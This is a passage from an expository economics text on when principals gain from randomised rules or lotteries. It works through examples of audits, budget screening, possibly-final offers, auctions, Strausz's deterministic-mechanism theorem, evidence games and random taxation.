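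In the third row the bank is as risk-averse as in the original audit, but the gain disappears. The two parties' exponents match and both mutual payoff functions are straight lines, so any lottery that leaves the bank's expected utility unchanged also leaves the auditor's expected payoff unchanged.

For other functions, we can compare the two curvatures at each action. Write u_P′ and u_P″ for the first and second derivatives of the principal's payoff with respect to the action, in a given state, and A for the agent's Arrow–Pratt coefficient. The slope of the mutual payoff function is u_P′/u_A′. Differentiating again with respect to the agent's utility gives

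g″ = (u_P″ + A × u_P′) / (u_A′)².

The denominator is positive, so the curve bends upward wherever u_P″ + A × u_P′ is positive. The first term measures the principal's own taste for risk in that state. The second depends on which way she wants to move the action. The agent's risk aversion makes lotteries more useful to her if she wants the action higher and less useful if she wants it lower.

The principal's payoff is g applied to the agent's utility. In states where both prefer higher actions, g is concave exactly when she is at least as risk-averse as he is, which is Pratt's comparison of two people's risk aversion. In *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, Sher (2011) finds that under the same kind of concavity, a listener gains nothing by randomising when a speaker presents evidence.

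### When there is something to gain

If every mutual payoff function is concave, each one equals its concave envelope. The principal's best payoff is then the maximum of Σ_s p_s g_s(u) over a single u, which she already gets without communication. Lotteries therefore gain her nothing, however many states there are. This is the case, for example, when the agent is risk-neutral and the principal's payoff is concave in the action in every state.

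Convexity somewhere on a curve is not enough for a gain if the principal does not want to use that part of the curve. For example, with square-root utility and a 70% chance of high standards, one of the auditor's curves is convex, but she still gives every bank the top score.

Let u₀ be the utility the agent gets from the principal's best uninformed action. If the envelope of some state with positive probability lies above that state's curve at u₀, the principal is certain to gain. In that state, she can replace the action with a lottery that she prefers and that keeps the agent's expected utility at u₀, while leaving her action in the other states unchanged.

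Iakovlev's health insurer is a case of this kind. The premium it would set without information gives applicants a utility of about 0.67, but for the riskiest type it would prefer a premium that leaves the applicant with 0.1. Its mutual payoff function for that type has a single hump around 0.1 and is nearly flat further away. At 0.67, the curve is at about 0.01 and its envelope is above 0.14. The best rule raises the insurer's overall payoff from about 0.21 to 0.27. Iakovlev specifies these curves directly and does not give the two parties' separate utility functions, which the calculation does not need.

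A gap at u₀ guarantees a gain, but the audit shows that a gain is possible without one. At ρ = 0.4, the uninformed auditor gives every bank a zero, so u₀ = 0. Both envelopes meet their curves there, since only a sure zero has an expected utility of zero. The auditor still gains by raising u slightly above u₀. This increases the weighted sum because the envelope for high standards rises with a slope of 1, while the curve for low standards starts flat.

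This can happen because u₀ is at the end of the scale. Suppose u₀ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the mutual payoff functions are smooth. If an envelope touches its curve at u₀, they have the same slope there. If they touch in every state, the weighted sum of the envelopes has the same slope at u₀ as the weighted sum of the curves, which is zero because u₀ is the uninformed optimum. A concave function is at its maximum where its slope is zero, so no other u does better. For smooth problems with an interior optimum, the principal therefore gains exactly when there is a gap at u₀.

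All of these conditions assume that the agent's utility always rises, or always falls, with the action. An agent who likes intermediate actions best might be indifferent between 0.2 and 0.8, so the principal could choose between them based on the agent's report, without using a lottery.

### A principal who wants to match the state

The audit requires extreme scores, but many decisions require an action close to some true value. In budgeting, for example, the state could be how much a project needs, and its manager could want as much money as possible regardless of the need. Suppose the state is 0 or 1, with probability 0.4 of being 1, and the principal's loss is the squared distance between her action and the state. The agent still wants the highest action and has square-root utility.

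Without communication, the principal's best action is the average state, 0.4, and her expected loss is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24. Her loss would be zero if she knew the state.

As functions of the agent's utility v, her payoffs are −(1 − v²)² in state 1 and −v⁴ in state 0. The second is concave. The first is convex for actions below 1/3 and concave above that, so its envelope starts as a straight line from v = 0 and joins the curve where the line is tangent to it. The tangency condition is

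1 − (1 − v²)² = v × 4v(1 − v²),

which gives v² = 2/3. The action there is 2/3, and the corresponding utility is 0.816. The uninformed action of 0.4 gives the agent a utility of 0.632, which is on the straight stretch, so there is a gap and the principal can gain.

The straight line has a slope of 1.089. She therefore chooses u to maximise

0.4(−1 + 1.089u) − 0.6u⁴,

which gives u = 0.566. Her rule is:

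- After the report "1", she takes the action 2/3 with probability 0.69 and the action 0 otherwise.
- After the report "0", she takes the action 0.32 for certain.

If the agent tells the truth, the principal's expected loss is about 0.215, roughly a tenth less than before. The whole improvement comes from state 0, where her loss falls from 0.16 to 0.10. In state 1 it rises slightly, from 0.36 to 0.38, because the risk that the action will be zero outweighs the benefit of an average action closer to the truth, at 0.46. Asking lowers the agent's expected utility from 0.632 to 0.566.

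The lottery no longer includes a very high action. In the audit, each extra point of score for a high-standards bank was worth the same to the auditor, so the top score in her lottery was 1. Here, raising the action the last bit towards 1 reduces the principal's loss very little but still adds to the agent's utility, so she prefers a smaller prize with a better chance of winning.

With linear utility, the payoffs are −(1 − v)² and −v². Both are concave, so the gain is zero. For other powers a^k with k below 1, the tangency condition implies that the lottery's upper action is 2(1 − k)/(2 − k).

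| k | Upper action in the lottery | Its probability | Sure action after "0" | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.081 |
| 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.150 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.215 |
| 0.75 or more | none | – | 0.40 | 0.240 |

The gain disappears well before the agent is risk-neutral. There is a gap at the uninformed action only if the upper action of the lottery is above 0.4, which requires k below 0.75. A principal with quadratic losses is also risk-averse, so the agent's aversion has to be strong enough to outweigh hers.

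Liking and disliking risk are also no longer symmetric. The principal gains nothing from an agent with utility a², though she does gain from one with square-root utility. For a^K with K above 1, the payoff in state 1 is always concave, and the payoff in state 0 is −v^(2/K), which is convex only if K is above 2. When K is above 2, the principal can gain again by answering the report "0" with a lottery. With K = 4, she answers "1" with a sure action of 0.54 and "0" with an 8% chance of the action 1. Her expected loss is 0.136, lower than the 0.150 she can achieve with the fourth-root agent, who would be his mirror image in the audit.

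## The case for lotteries when agents differ in their tolerance for risk

Both kinds of bank ranked lotteries the same way, so the auditor could never make honesty strictly better than lying. The budgeting scheme of Miller and colleagues avoids this problem by using a difference in the types' tolerance for risk.

### A sure budget or a risky one

A head office, the principal, funds a division of type High or Low. A budget of x produces benefits of V_H(x) or V_L(x). Head office and the division both enjoy the benefits, but only head office counts the cost, so its surplus is V(x) − x. Both benefit functions are concave, so both types are risk-averse. Miller and colleagues assume that an extra dollar produces more benefit in a High division than in a Low one once budgets are large, and that High has the lower Arrow–Pratt coefficient of risk aversion at every budget.

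For example, let V_L(x) = ln x and V_H(x) = 4√x. The coefficients of absolute risk aversion are 1/x for Low and 1/(2x) for High. A principal who knew the type would raise the budget until the last unit of money produced one unit of benefit, so Low would get a budget of 1 and High a budget of 4. Her surplus would be 8 − 4 = 4 from High and 0 − 1 = −1 from Low. The negative sign doesn't matter, because adding a constant to ln x wouldn't change any decision.

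If she simply offered budgets of 1 and 4, both types would take the 4. Suppose she offers a choice between 1 for certain and a lottery that pays 4 with probability 1 − ε and a small budget s otherwise. Low is indifferent when

(1 − ε) ln 4 + ε ln s = 0, or ε = ln 4 / (ln 4 − ln s).

| Bad prize s | Probability of the bad prize | Expected surplus from High |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 2.93 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | 3.16 |
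| 0.0001 | 0.13 | 3.48 |
| 0.000001 | 0.09 | 3.64 |
| one trillionth | 0.05 | 3.81 |

As the bad prize falls, the surplus from High rises towards the first-best of 4, while Low keeps his first-best budget.

High strictly prefers each of these lotteries to the sure budget. For instance, the lottery with s = 0.01 is worth 6.24 to him, while a sure budget of 1 is worth 4. Low is indifferent, but this principal, unlike the auditor, can break the tie with little loss. Raising the sure budget to 1.01 makes Low strictly prefer it and reduces the principal's surplus by about 0.00005.

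### Why the lottery has two prizes, one of them terrible

At the first-best budgets, Low envies High but High does not envy Low, so the principal only has to deter Low from claiming to be High. If Low strictly preferred his own option, the principal could cut his budget and give High more.

High then needs no further incentive to be honest. By Pratt's theorem, V_H is an increasing convex function of V_L, in this example 4e^(V_L/2), so any lottery that Low finds exactly as good as a sure budget is better than that budget for High.

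Low should not face a lottery himself. If he did, the principal could replace it with his certainty equivalent, which gives the same benefit at a lower average cost. The change would also make Low's option less tempting to High, who is less risk-averse and values the lottery above Low's certainty equivalent.

The concave envelope shows why High's lottery needs only two prizes. This time the horizontal axis is the utility v that *Low* would get from a budget. That budget is e^v, and the principal's surplus from giving it to High is

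g(v) = 4e^(v/2) − e^v.

The principal wants the highest average of g for a given average of v, because the average of v determines how much the lottery tempts Low. As before, the solution lies on the envelope, and any point on a straight section of it needs only two budgets. Miller and colleagues reach the same result by splitting any longer lottery into two-prize lotteries that Low values equally. At least one of these must serve the principal as well as the original does.

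The curve g is convex for budgets below 1 and concave above that. If budgets can come arbitrarily close to zero, v can fall without limit, and g approaches 0 as v falls. A straight line from a point far to the left to the top of the curve, at a height of 4, is almost flat, so the envelope is close to 4 at every v, including the utility Low gets from his first-best budget.

Cutting the bad prize from 0.01 to one millionth lowers Low's utility by 9.2 if that prize occurs, but lowers High's by only about 0.4. Because the smaller prize deters Low more, the principal can make it rarer, and High gains far more from that than he loses from the cut. Lotteries with rare and extreme outcomes also deter misreporting by taxpayers in *A Lagrangian Approach to Optimal Randomization* (2025).

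### How low the bad prize has to go

The approach to the first-best is very slow. Solving Low's condition for the bad prize gives

s = 4^(−(1 − ε)/ε).

If one unit of budget is a million dollars, a 10% chance of the bad prize requires a budget of $3.81. A 5% chance requires less than a thousandth of a cent. With a bad prize of one cent, the chance of getting it is still 7%.

Most principals face some minimum budget well above that. They do better if they also give Low more than his first-best budget and set High's good prize below High's first-best budget. The next table shows the best scheme for several minimum budgets when the two types are equally common. For comparison, the principal would earn 1.178 by giving everyone a budget of 1.87, and 1.5 by knowing each agent's type.

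| Minimum budget | Low's sure budget | High's good prize | Probability that High gets the minimum | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.83 | 1.99 | 0.03 | 1.179 |
| 0.01 | 1.62 | 2.61 | 0.09 | 1.209 |
| 0.0001 | 1.38 | 3.20 | 0.08 | 1.290 |
| 0.000001 | 1.26 | 3.45 | 0.07 | 1.342 |

In each row, the bad prize is the lowest the principal is allowed to give. Miller and colleagues prove that this choice is optimal if Low is also more averse than High to downside risk, which they measure by −V‴/V″. The condition holds here because the measure is 2/x for Low and 3/(2x) for High.

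If the minimum is about 0.14 or more, the lottery is no longer worthwhile and she should give everyone the same budget. The mix of types also matters because it changes the best single budget but not High's good prize, and the lottery is worthwhile only if the prize is larger. With a minimum of 0.01, the prize is larger as long as fewer than 72% of divisions are High. Miller and colleagues find more generally that if screening is worthwhile at some share of Low types, it is worthwhile at every larger share.

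The more extreme the lottery, the more exactly the principal must also know Low's risk aversion. Suppose his coefficient of relative risk aversion is 0.95 instead of the 1 implied by ln x. The first table's lottery with a bad prize of 0.01 is then worth a sure 1.16 to him, and the lottery with a bad prize of one millionth is worth 1.48. In both cases he claims to be High rather than take the sure budget of 1. The principal can guard against this by raising the sure budget, but she must raise it more as the bad prize shrinks. The lotteries that look best in theory depend on Low's preferences over budgets so small that nobody is likely to have seen him choose among them.

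### When the first-best stays out of reach

Miller and colleagues make too broad a claim when they say that the principal can come arbitrarily close to the first-best whenever V_L′/V_H′, the ratio of Low's marginal benefit to High's, grows without bound as the budget approaches its minimum. They give constant relative risk aversion with a minimum of zero as an example.

Let V_L(x) = 2√x and V_H(x) = (4√2/3)x^(3/4). The first-best budgets are again 1 and 4, High is again less risk-averse, and the ratio of Low's marginal benefit to High's is x^(−1/4)/√2, which grows without bound as x falls to zero. But Low's utility at zero is only 0. His first-best budget gives him 2, and High's would give him 4, so a lottery between 4 and 0 deters him only if the zero comes up at least half the time. High's expected surplus is then 0.67, half its first-best value of 1.33, and it can't be improved by reducing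 the lower budget, which is already zero.

Lotteries do not help the principal in this example. If v is Low's utility, the surplus from High is (2/3)v^(3/2) − v²/4. The linear part of this function's envelope ends at a budget of 0.79, and the principal never uses it because she never wants to give Low less than his first-best of 1. With equal shares of the two types, the half-and-half lottery earns her 0.833, less than the 1.008 she earns from a single budget of 1.71. The example also contradicts the paper's claim that screening is always profitable when the ratio is unbounded.

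The gap is in the proof, which uses a lottery whose good prize is High's first-best budget, lets the probability of that prize approach one, and chooses the bad prize to keep Low indifferent. Low's utility from the bad prize must then fall to minus infinity, a condition that the published proposition omits. The paper's conclusion mentions benefits to Low that "fall without bound", but states that constant relative risk aversion guarantees this, which is true only if Low's coefficient is at least 1. The proof works if the proposition also requires Low's utility to be unbounded below. The example with ln x meets this requirement because its coefficient is exactly 1.

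Even a coefficient above 1 may not be enough in practice. Miller and colleagues define x as a change from the agent's existing wealth. If Low has money of his own that the principal cannot take, a budget of zero leaves him with finite utility. His savings then act like a minimum budget in the table above.

### If the productive type is the cautious one

The scheme fails if High is more risk-averse than Low, because V_H is then a concave function of V_L. Subtracting the cost of the budget makes the curve even more concave, so it has no straight stretch to exploit. The principal can do no better than give both types the same fixed budget.

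Miller and colleagues argue that the helpful case is common in firms, and their student survey is consistent with this. A division's aversion to risk may come from diminishing returns to money. A talented manager gets more from each worker and sustains those gains as the division grows, so returns diminish more slowly and the division can better tolerate an uncertain budget. The argument is plausible for managers who stay effective as their divisions grow, but less so for one who runs an excellent small laboratory that needs a steady minimum budget to survive.

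Instead of running a lottery, a principal may be able to leave a division exposed to existing risks, as when a venture capital fund declines to protect entrepreneurs against some rare disaster. Insurers sort customers in a similar way. In *A Principal-Agent Mean-Field Game Model of Insurance with Risk Interdependence* (2026), an insurer offers a cheaper contract and a more expensive one that removes more risk. The more expensive contract appeals more to risk-averse customers, so less risk-averse customers keep more of the risk.

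Varying the budget over time can also replace chance. If a division cannot save or borrow, a generous budget with a short period of almost no funding deters Low as a lottery does, provided that utility adds up across periods. Miller and colleagues show that the two schemes are equivalent if the principal can freely choose the length of each period.

### Offers that may be final

When a principal sells something, the incentive to lie is reversed. Eager buyers, who value the item highly, want to pass for reluctant ones and pay less. The seller should therefore attach risk to the option meant for reluctant buyers.

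Miller, Piankov and Zeckhauser (2006), in *Possibly-Final Offers*, study a seller who names a high price and, if the buyer refuses, sometimes walks away. Otherwise she comes back with a lower price. Suppose half of all buyers value the item at 2 and half at 1. A fixed price of either 1 or 2 earns 1 on average. Let a buyer's utility from a net gain of x be √x, and let q be the probability that a refusal brings a second offer at a price of 1. An eager buyer accepts a first price of p if √(2 − p) ≥ q, so the seller can ask 2 − q². Her average revenue is

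0.5(2 − q²) + 0.5q = 1 + 0.5(q − q²).

This is largest at q = 1/2. She opens at 1.75, walks away from half of the buyers who refuse, and earns 1.125.

The gain of 0.125 equals the auditor's at even odds, and the two problems have the same formula for utilities of the form x^k. The seller gains nothing if buyers are risk-neutral. At k = 0.1, she opens at 1.92, makes a second offer 77% of the time and earns 1.348. If she knew each buyer's value, she could earn at most 1.5. Miller, Piankov and Zeckhauser prove that her profit approaches the full-information level as buyers become more risk-averse.

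Reluctant buyers face the lottery, but their attitude to risk is irrelevant. They pay their full value if they get the second offer, so they gain nothing from it. An eager buyer who refuses the first offer risks losing a net gain of 1. The seller loses some sales by not always making a second offer, but *Possibly-Final Offers* explains that as risk aversion rises, the benefit of a higher first price comes to outweigh this loss. The *Supplementary Material* (2005) notes that when the share of eager buyers equals the low value divided by the high one, a possibly-final offer is optimal for the seller if eager buyers are at all risk-averse. This example meets that condition, since the two fixed prices earn the same.

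Like the auditor, the seller has to keep her promise. If eager buyers expect her to always come back with a price of 1, they will refuse to pay 1.75.

Risk aversion also matters in longer negotiations. Hwang (2025) models a seller and a buyer who pay a fixed cost for each round of bargaining and do not discount the future. In that setting, gradual price cuts are effective only if the buyer is risk-averse.

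### Auctions in which low bidders carry the risk

With several buyers, the seller can make each one's chance of winning depend on the bids. In a high-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays his own bid. In an English auction, the price rises until one bidder remains, so the winner pays roughly the second-highest value. In *Optimal Auctions with Risk Averse Buyers*, Maskin and Riley (1984) prove that the high-bid auction earns more than the English auction when buyers are risk-averse. For example, if two bidders have square-root utility and their values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, each bids two thirds of his value in the high-bid auction. The seller then earns 0.444 on average, compared with 0.333 in the English auction.

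Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *On Risk Aversion in Auctions*, explain why risk aversion raises bids in one format and may lower them in another. They call one action safer than another if anyone who prefers it would still prefer it after becoming more risk-averse. Suppose a bidder in a high-bid auction values the item at 10 and is choosing between bids of 6 and 4. He gets 0 if he loses. Bidding 6 gives him 4 instead of 0 if only that bid would win, and 4 instead of 6 if both would. The higher bid is safer because, in these two cases, its payoff of 4 lies between the lower bid's payoffs of 0 and 6.

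The ranking can reverse if bidders do not know what the item is worth. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, raising a bid can replace a known outside option with a purchase that may turn out badly. Pease and Whitmeyer show that greater risk aversion then lowers bids. A seller who wants to use risk as a threat must therefore make losing the risky outcome.

The high-bid auction does this only crudely. Maskin and Riley find that it puts the most risk on eager buyers, who should bear the least. The seller could instead charge bidders for insurance that leaves each as well off losing as winning. But when the item has a known monetary value to each buyer, the seller then earns only as much as in an English auction, because insured buyers have less reason to bid high.

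In the best auction, low bidders carry the risk. Buyers with a small chance of winning pay a penalty if they lose, while very eager buyers receive money if they lose. The seller fully insures the most eager type. The seller earns less from reluctant buyers than it would by fully insuring them, but the risk they bear stops eager buyers from imitating them. Maskin and Riley credit Steven Matthews's *Selling to risk averse buyers with unobservable tastes* (1983) with the same result on insuring the most eager buyer under constant absolute risk aversion.

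When there is a single buyer, the seller refuses him if his value is low, sells to him for certain if it is high, and offers him only a chance of the item if it is in between. If he were risk-neutral, she would either refuse him or sell to him for certain. Imposing risk is also no help to the seller if a buyer's eagerness doesn't affect his marginal utility of money. The risk then hurts a buyer who misstates his eagerness no more than it hurts the buyer it is meant for, so she should insure everyone.

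*Reduced Forms* (2026) summarises a 2022 extension by Gershkov and colleagues to preferences that depart from expected utility but have constant risk aversion. Let g(x) be the certainty equivalent of a chance x of winning one dollar. The seller's expected revenue from a buyer with value θ and a chance x of winning is the average over θ of

θx − ((1 − F(θ))/f(θ)) × g(x),

where F(θ) is the probability that a buyer's value is at most θ, and f is the corresponding density. The second term reflects what the seller must leave to buyers with higher values to stop them from imitating this one. Because they are risk-averse, they value a chance x at less than x, which makes chances a cheap thing to offer.

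If there is one buyer, whose value θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and g(x) = x², the expression becomes θx − (1 − θ)x². Apart from a constant, this is the auditor's objective with θ in place of the probability of high standards. A buyer with a value of 0.4 gets the item with probability 1/3, and a buyer with a value above 2/3 gets it for certain. Average revenue is 0.275, compared with 0.25 from the best fixed price.

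### Random prices and a test for small risks

In these schemes chance decides who gets the item, but the seller could also randomise the price. Maskin and Riley show that she should not do so if risk aversion falls with eagerness or does not rise too fast. Their counterexample has a risk-neutral, reluctant buyer who values the item at 1 and a risk-averse, eager buyer who values it at 2. The seller offers a choice between a sure price of 2 and a random price that is 0 two thirds of the time and 3 otherwise. The random price averages 1, so the reluctant buyer accepts it. The eager buyer's utility from paying t is ln(3 − t), which is minus infinity at a price of 3, so he pays 2 for certain. The seller captures the full value from both. As in the budgeting example, the result depends on an outcome that one type cannot tolerate at any probability.

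In a 1988 paper, Richard Arnott and Joseph Stiglitz classified the situations in which randomisation helps, including those where the agent's actions are hidden as well as those where his type is. A calculation with small risks shows the trade-off in selling. Suppose the seller serves both types and adds a price risk with variance σ² to the reluctant buyer's contract. To keep him as a customer, she must lower his average price by about A_r σ²/2, where A_r is his Arrow–Pratt coefficient. The eager buyer, with coefficient A_e, now finds that contract less attractive by (A_e − A_r)σ²/2, and she can raise his sure price by the same amount. If a share μ of buyers are eager, she gains when

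μ(A_e − A_r) > (1 − μ)A_r, or A_e > A_r/μ.

When half the buyers are eager, a small price risk benefits the seller only if the eager buyers are more than twice as risk-averse as the others. But if eagerness works like additional wealth, as Maskin and Riley often assume, eager buyers will usually be less risk-averse, and a fixed price for each contract is better.

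## The case that fixed rules do as well

Most applied work on private information considers only fixed rules. Strausz (2004), in *Deterministic versus Stochastic Mechanisms in Principal–Agent Models*, gives pricing, regulation, taxation and insurance as examples. Economists have long known that lotteries can do better in principle, but several theorems justify using only fixed rules under assumptions that many real problems satisfy.

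### When the principal can pay for honesty

Suppose a principal orders a quantity x from a firm and pays it t. The firm's payoff is u_i(x) + t, where i is its privately known type, and the principal's payoff is v_i(x) − t. Both payoffs are linear in money, so a random payment has the same effect as its average, and only lotteries over x could change the outcome.

In the simplest case, the firm's payoff is also linear in x and the principal's is concave in x. The principal can then replace every lottery with its average quantity without changing the firm's incentives or lowering her own payoff. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (2025) gives this as a condition under which a designer loses nothing by using fixed rules.

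Strausz's theorem does not require linearity or concavity in x. It assumes that a more efficient firm gets a higher payoff from any given order, that increasing its order never costs it more than it would cost a less efficient firm, and that any firm can refuse to deal and get 0. Under these assumptions, suitable payments make a fixed rule incentive compatible as long as more efficient types never receive smaller orders than less efficient ones.

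The proof starts with a simpler problem. Ignore every incentive constraint except those that stop each type from imitating the next less efficient one, and suppose that only the least efficient firm can refuse. The principal then pays each type just enough to satisfy its remaining constraint, so her choice of orders determines all the payments. Let p_i be the probability of type i and P_i the probability of a more efficient type. After substituting for the payments, her expected payoff is the sum over types of the average of

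c_i(x) = p_i (v_i(x) + u_i(x)) − P_i (u_{i+1}(x) − u_i(x)).

The first term is the total surplus from type i. The second is the extra pay that more efficient types can demand because they could pretend to be type i.

The average of c_i over a lottery cannot exceed the highest value of c_i, so in the simpler problem the principal does best with a single quantity for each type. If these quantities never fall as efficiency rises, they also satisfy the constraints she ignored. No other rule, with or without lotteries, can then do better, because these quantities are the best choice even under fewer constraints.

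If the quantities do fall somewhere, the best fixed rule has to bunch some types, that is, give them the same order and payment. Lotteries can therefore help only if the best fixed rule involves bunching, and Strausz notes that in most applications it does not. The result holds whatever the parties' attitudes to risk in x, even if both like such risk.

The case for fixed rules depends on linearity in money, however. The seller whose offers may be final faces buyers with square-root utility from their net gain. The value of a price cut to such a buyer depends on the risk he bears, so the seller's payoff is no longer a simple average over outcomes.

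### A schedule that no fixed rule can follow

Textbooks had offered a different condition: lotteries are useless if more efficient types have less concave utility in x, and so are less averse to risk in it. Strausz refutes this with an example in which two types are equally likely. Type 1's cost of producing x is x². Type 2's cost is x²/2 up to x = 2, and 2x − 2 above that. Type 2 is more efficient and less risk-averse, and is indifferent to risk in quantities above 2. But the principal values each unit from type 1 at 10 and each unit from type 2 at only 1.

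If she knew the type, she would order 5 from type 1 and 1 from type 2. In the proof's simpler problem, she orders 3 from type 1 and pays 9, and orders 1 from type 2 and pays 5.5. This would earn her 8.25, but type 1 would gain 4.5 by claiming to be type 2.

No payments can make a fixed rule of this kind work. Type 1 must receive enough extra pay to cover the extra cost of its larger order, but the extra units cost type 2 less, so type 2 would want that order too. The best fixed rule bunches the two types, so both produce 11/4 for a payment of 121/16. The principal earns 121/16, or 7.5625.

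Now suppose the principal keeps this contract for type 1 and offers type 2 a payment of 119/16 for an order that is equally likely to be 2 or 10/3. The average order is 8/3, slightly less than 11/4. Type 2 does not mind the risk and gets 4.10, compared with 4.06 from type 1's contract. Type 1 would lose 0.12 by taking type 2's contract and gets exactly 0 from its own. Both therefore tell the truth, and she earns 91/12, or 7.5833.

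The gain is small, but more extreme lotteries increase it. Strausz gives a family of such lotteries in which type 1 produces 3 for a payment of 9, while type 2 usually produces 1 but occasionally must produce a very large quantity.

| Chance of the large order | Size of the large order | Payment to type 2 | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 6.78 | 7.94 |
| 0.01 | 22.2 | 5.92 | 8.15 |
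| 0.001 | 68.1 | 5.63 | 8.22 |

The payoff approaches 8.25. The large order works like the terrible budget in Miller and colleagues' scheme, and limiting the order's size would likewise limit the gain.

The textbook argument was to replace each lottery with its average. In the first lottery above, a sure order of 8/3 would suit type 2 just as well, but type 1 would then gain 0.33 by claiming to be type 2. Unlike a fixed rule, a lottery can give the more efficient type a smaller order on average.

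Types do not even have to differ in their attitude to risk. Vieira (2011), in *Suboptimal Deterministic Contracts*, extends Strausz's theorem to a continuum of types and gives an example in which producing q costs the agent (1 − θ)q³. The agent's type θ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. All types with a positive cost have the same preferences over lotteries, because they rank lotteries over q by the average of q³. The principal would like q to equal 1 − θ, so she wants less from more efficient types. Her best fixed rule sets q = 1/2 for everyone and earns her 1/8.

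Vieira's lottery usually sets q at 1 − θ and otherwise at a large number k. The probabilities make the average of q³ equal to 1 after every report, and every type receives the same payment. This is the auditor's method, applied to a problem where the principal could have used payments to separate the types. The principal's payoff is 0.132 with k = 10 and 0.163 with k = 100, and it approaches 1/6 as k grows.

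### Evidence and yes-or-no decisions

Lotteries can also be useless when there are no payments but the agent has evidence. In Glazer and Rubinstein's *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006), the agent is a speaker who wants the principal, a listener, to accept a request. The listener wants to accept it in some states and reject it in others. Each state allows the speaker to make certain statements, so making a statement proves that the speaker is in a state that allows it.

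In one example, five independent facts are each equally likely to support the speaker or not. The listener wants to accept his request if at least three support him, but he has time to show her only two. If she accepts whenever he shows two supporting facts, she makes a mistake in 10 of the 32 possible states. She does better by dividing the facts into a group of three and a group of two, and accepting only if he shows two supporting facts from the same group. Whenever at least three facts support him, two of them share a group, so she never wrongly rejects him. She wrongly accepts in only four states. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better, even one that accepts some statements with a probability between 0 and 1.

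Their proof that the listener needs no lotteries starts with the lowest acceptance probability strictly between 0 and 1, and with all the states in which the speaker can do no better than that. The listener could lower this probability to 0 or raise it to the next one in use (or to 1 if there is none). Neither change affects the outcome in any other state. Her payoff is linear in the probability, so at least one of the changes does not hurt her. Repeating this step eventually removes every lottery.

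The listener does not need to commit to her rule in advance either. For any best rule in a problem with finitely many states, there is an equilibrium in which she would want to follow it after hearing the speaker. Suppose she is choosing a television guest and wants someone with firm views. The candidate is a hawk or a dove with probability 0.2 each, a pretender who can pass for either with probability 0.3, or an ignorant person who can only stay silent with probability 0.3. Her best rule is to invite anyone who expresses a view. If pretenders always posed as doves, she would want to turn apparent doves away, since most would be pretenders. But if pretenders pose as doves between one third and two thirds of the time, she is willing to invite both apparent hawks and apparent doves. Pretenders have no reason to change how often they choose each pose, because either one gets them invited.

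Sher traced both results to the condition that the listener's utility is a concave transformation of the speaker's. The same condition decides whether lotteries help when reports can't be verified. A yes-or-no decision always meets it, because the speaker has only two possible utilities and any two points can be joined by a straight line, which counts as concave. An auditor who could only pass or fail a bank would therefore gain nothing from lotteries.

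The condition carries over to evidence when actions can vary continuously. If the listener replaces each lottery with its certainty equivalent for the speaker, each of his statements is worth as much to him as before, so he has no reason to change what he presents. The listener's payoff is concave in the speaker's utility, so she does at least as well as she did with the lotteries.

Glazer and Rubinstein's own example shows that the condition can fail with three actions. We can recast the example as a loan decision. A large loan is right for 40% of borrowers and a small one for the other 60%. The lender earns 1 from the right loan, −1 from the wrong one and 0 from none. Every borrower values a large loan at 1, a small one at s and no loan at 0, with s between 0 and 1. Borrowers who should get a small loan have a document that proves this, but they can hide the document.

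The best fixed rule gives a small loan to anyone who shows the document and nothing to anyone else, and it earns the lender 0.6. This rule requires commitment, because the lender knows that a borrower without the document should get a large loan. She can do better with a lottery that gives borrowers without the document a large loan with probability s. Borrowers who have the document are still willing to show it, and she earns 0.6 + 0.4s. The more risk-averse the borrowers are, the higher s is and the more she gains. For borrowers who should get a large loan, her payoff is 0, −1 and 1 when their utility is 0, s and 1, so it is not concave in their utility.

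Suppose now that the document does not exist and the lender has only the borrower's word.

| | Best fixed rule | Best rule with lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable reports | 0.2 | 0.6 + 0.4s |
| With the document | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.4s |

Without the document, as in the audit, a fixed rule cannot use the borrower's answers, so the lender gives everyone a small loan. With the document, only one kind of borrower can imitate the other, so the lender can give the two kinds different utilities. Once she can use lotteries, the document does not raise her best payoff, but it makes honesty more reliable. If she sets the chance of a large loan slightly below s, borrowers with the document strictly prefer to show it, whereas the auditor could not create a strict preference for honesty.

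Randomness is useful for another reason when the listener can check one of the speaker's claims. Glazer and Rubinstein showed in a 2004 paper that she often does best to choose the claim at random. The speaker then has to worry about every claim, even if he is risk-neutral.

### Random taxes

Governments would like to support people with low earning ability but can observe only earnings. If support is generous, able people may work less to qualify for it. Joseph Stiglitz in 1982, and Dagobert Brito and colleagues in 1995, showed that random taxes can sometimes help. Gauthier and Laroque (2024) explain why in *Weak redistribution and certainty equivalent domination*. Making the after-tax income meant for low earners uncertain hurts them, but it also discourages able people from imitating them, so the government can redistribute more.

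Whether random taxes are worthwhile depends on who dislikes risk more. In *The Undesirability of Randomized Income Taxation under Decreasing Risk Aversion*, Hellwig (2005) proves that they are undesirable if risk aversion never rises with ability and the government is utilitarian (it adds up everyone's utility with equal weight). The condition on risk aversion is plausible, since studies usually find that poorer people are more risk-averse. According to *Optimal random taxation and redistribution* (2022), Hellwig's result covers a continuum of skill levels and general preferences over several goods.

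Gauthier and Laroque give a simple argument for a special case in which utility is linear in the effort of earning. If the government replaces each random income with its certainty equivalent, everyone gets the same utility from consumption as before, and the government saves the difference between the average income and the certainty equivalent. A utilitarian government can return the savings by letting people work less, so total utility rises. The new incomes must also be incentive compatible, which requires that certainty equivalents never rise with people's other resources. If the government gives some people more weight than others, the argument can fail, because restoring incentives may shift utility away from those it favours.

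Gauthier and Laroque (2024), in *Random redistribution and discrimination*, find a counterpart to Strausz's theorem for a government that cares only about the worst-off. They write its objective as an average, over types and over each type's lottery, of a function of after-tax income. The same proof then applies, so random taxes can help only if the best fixed schedule gives at least two types the same income.

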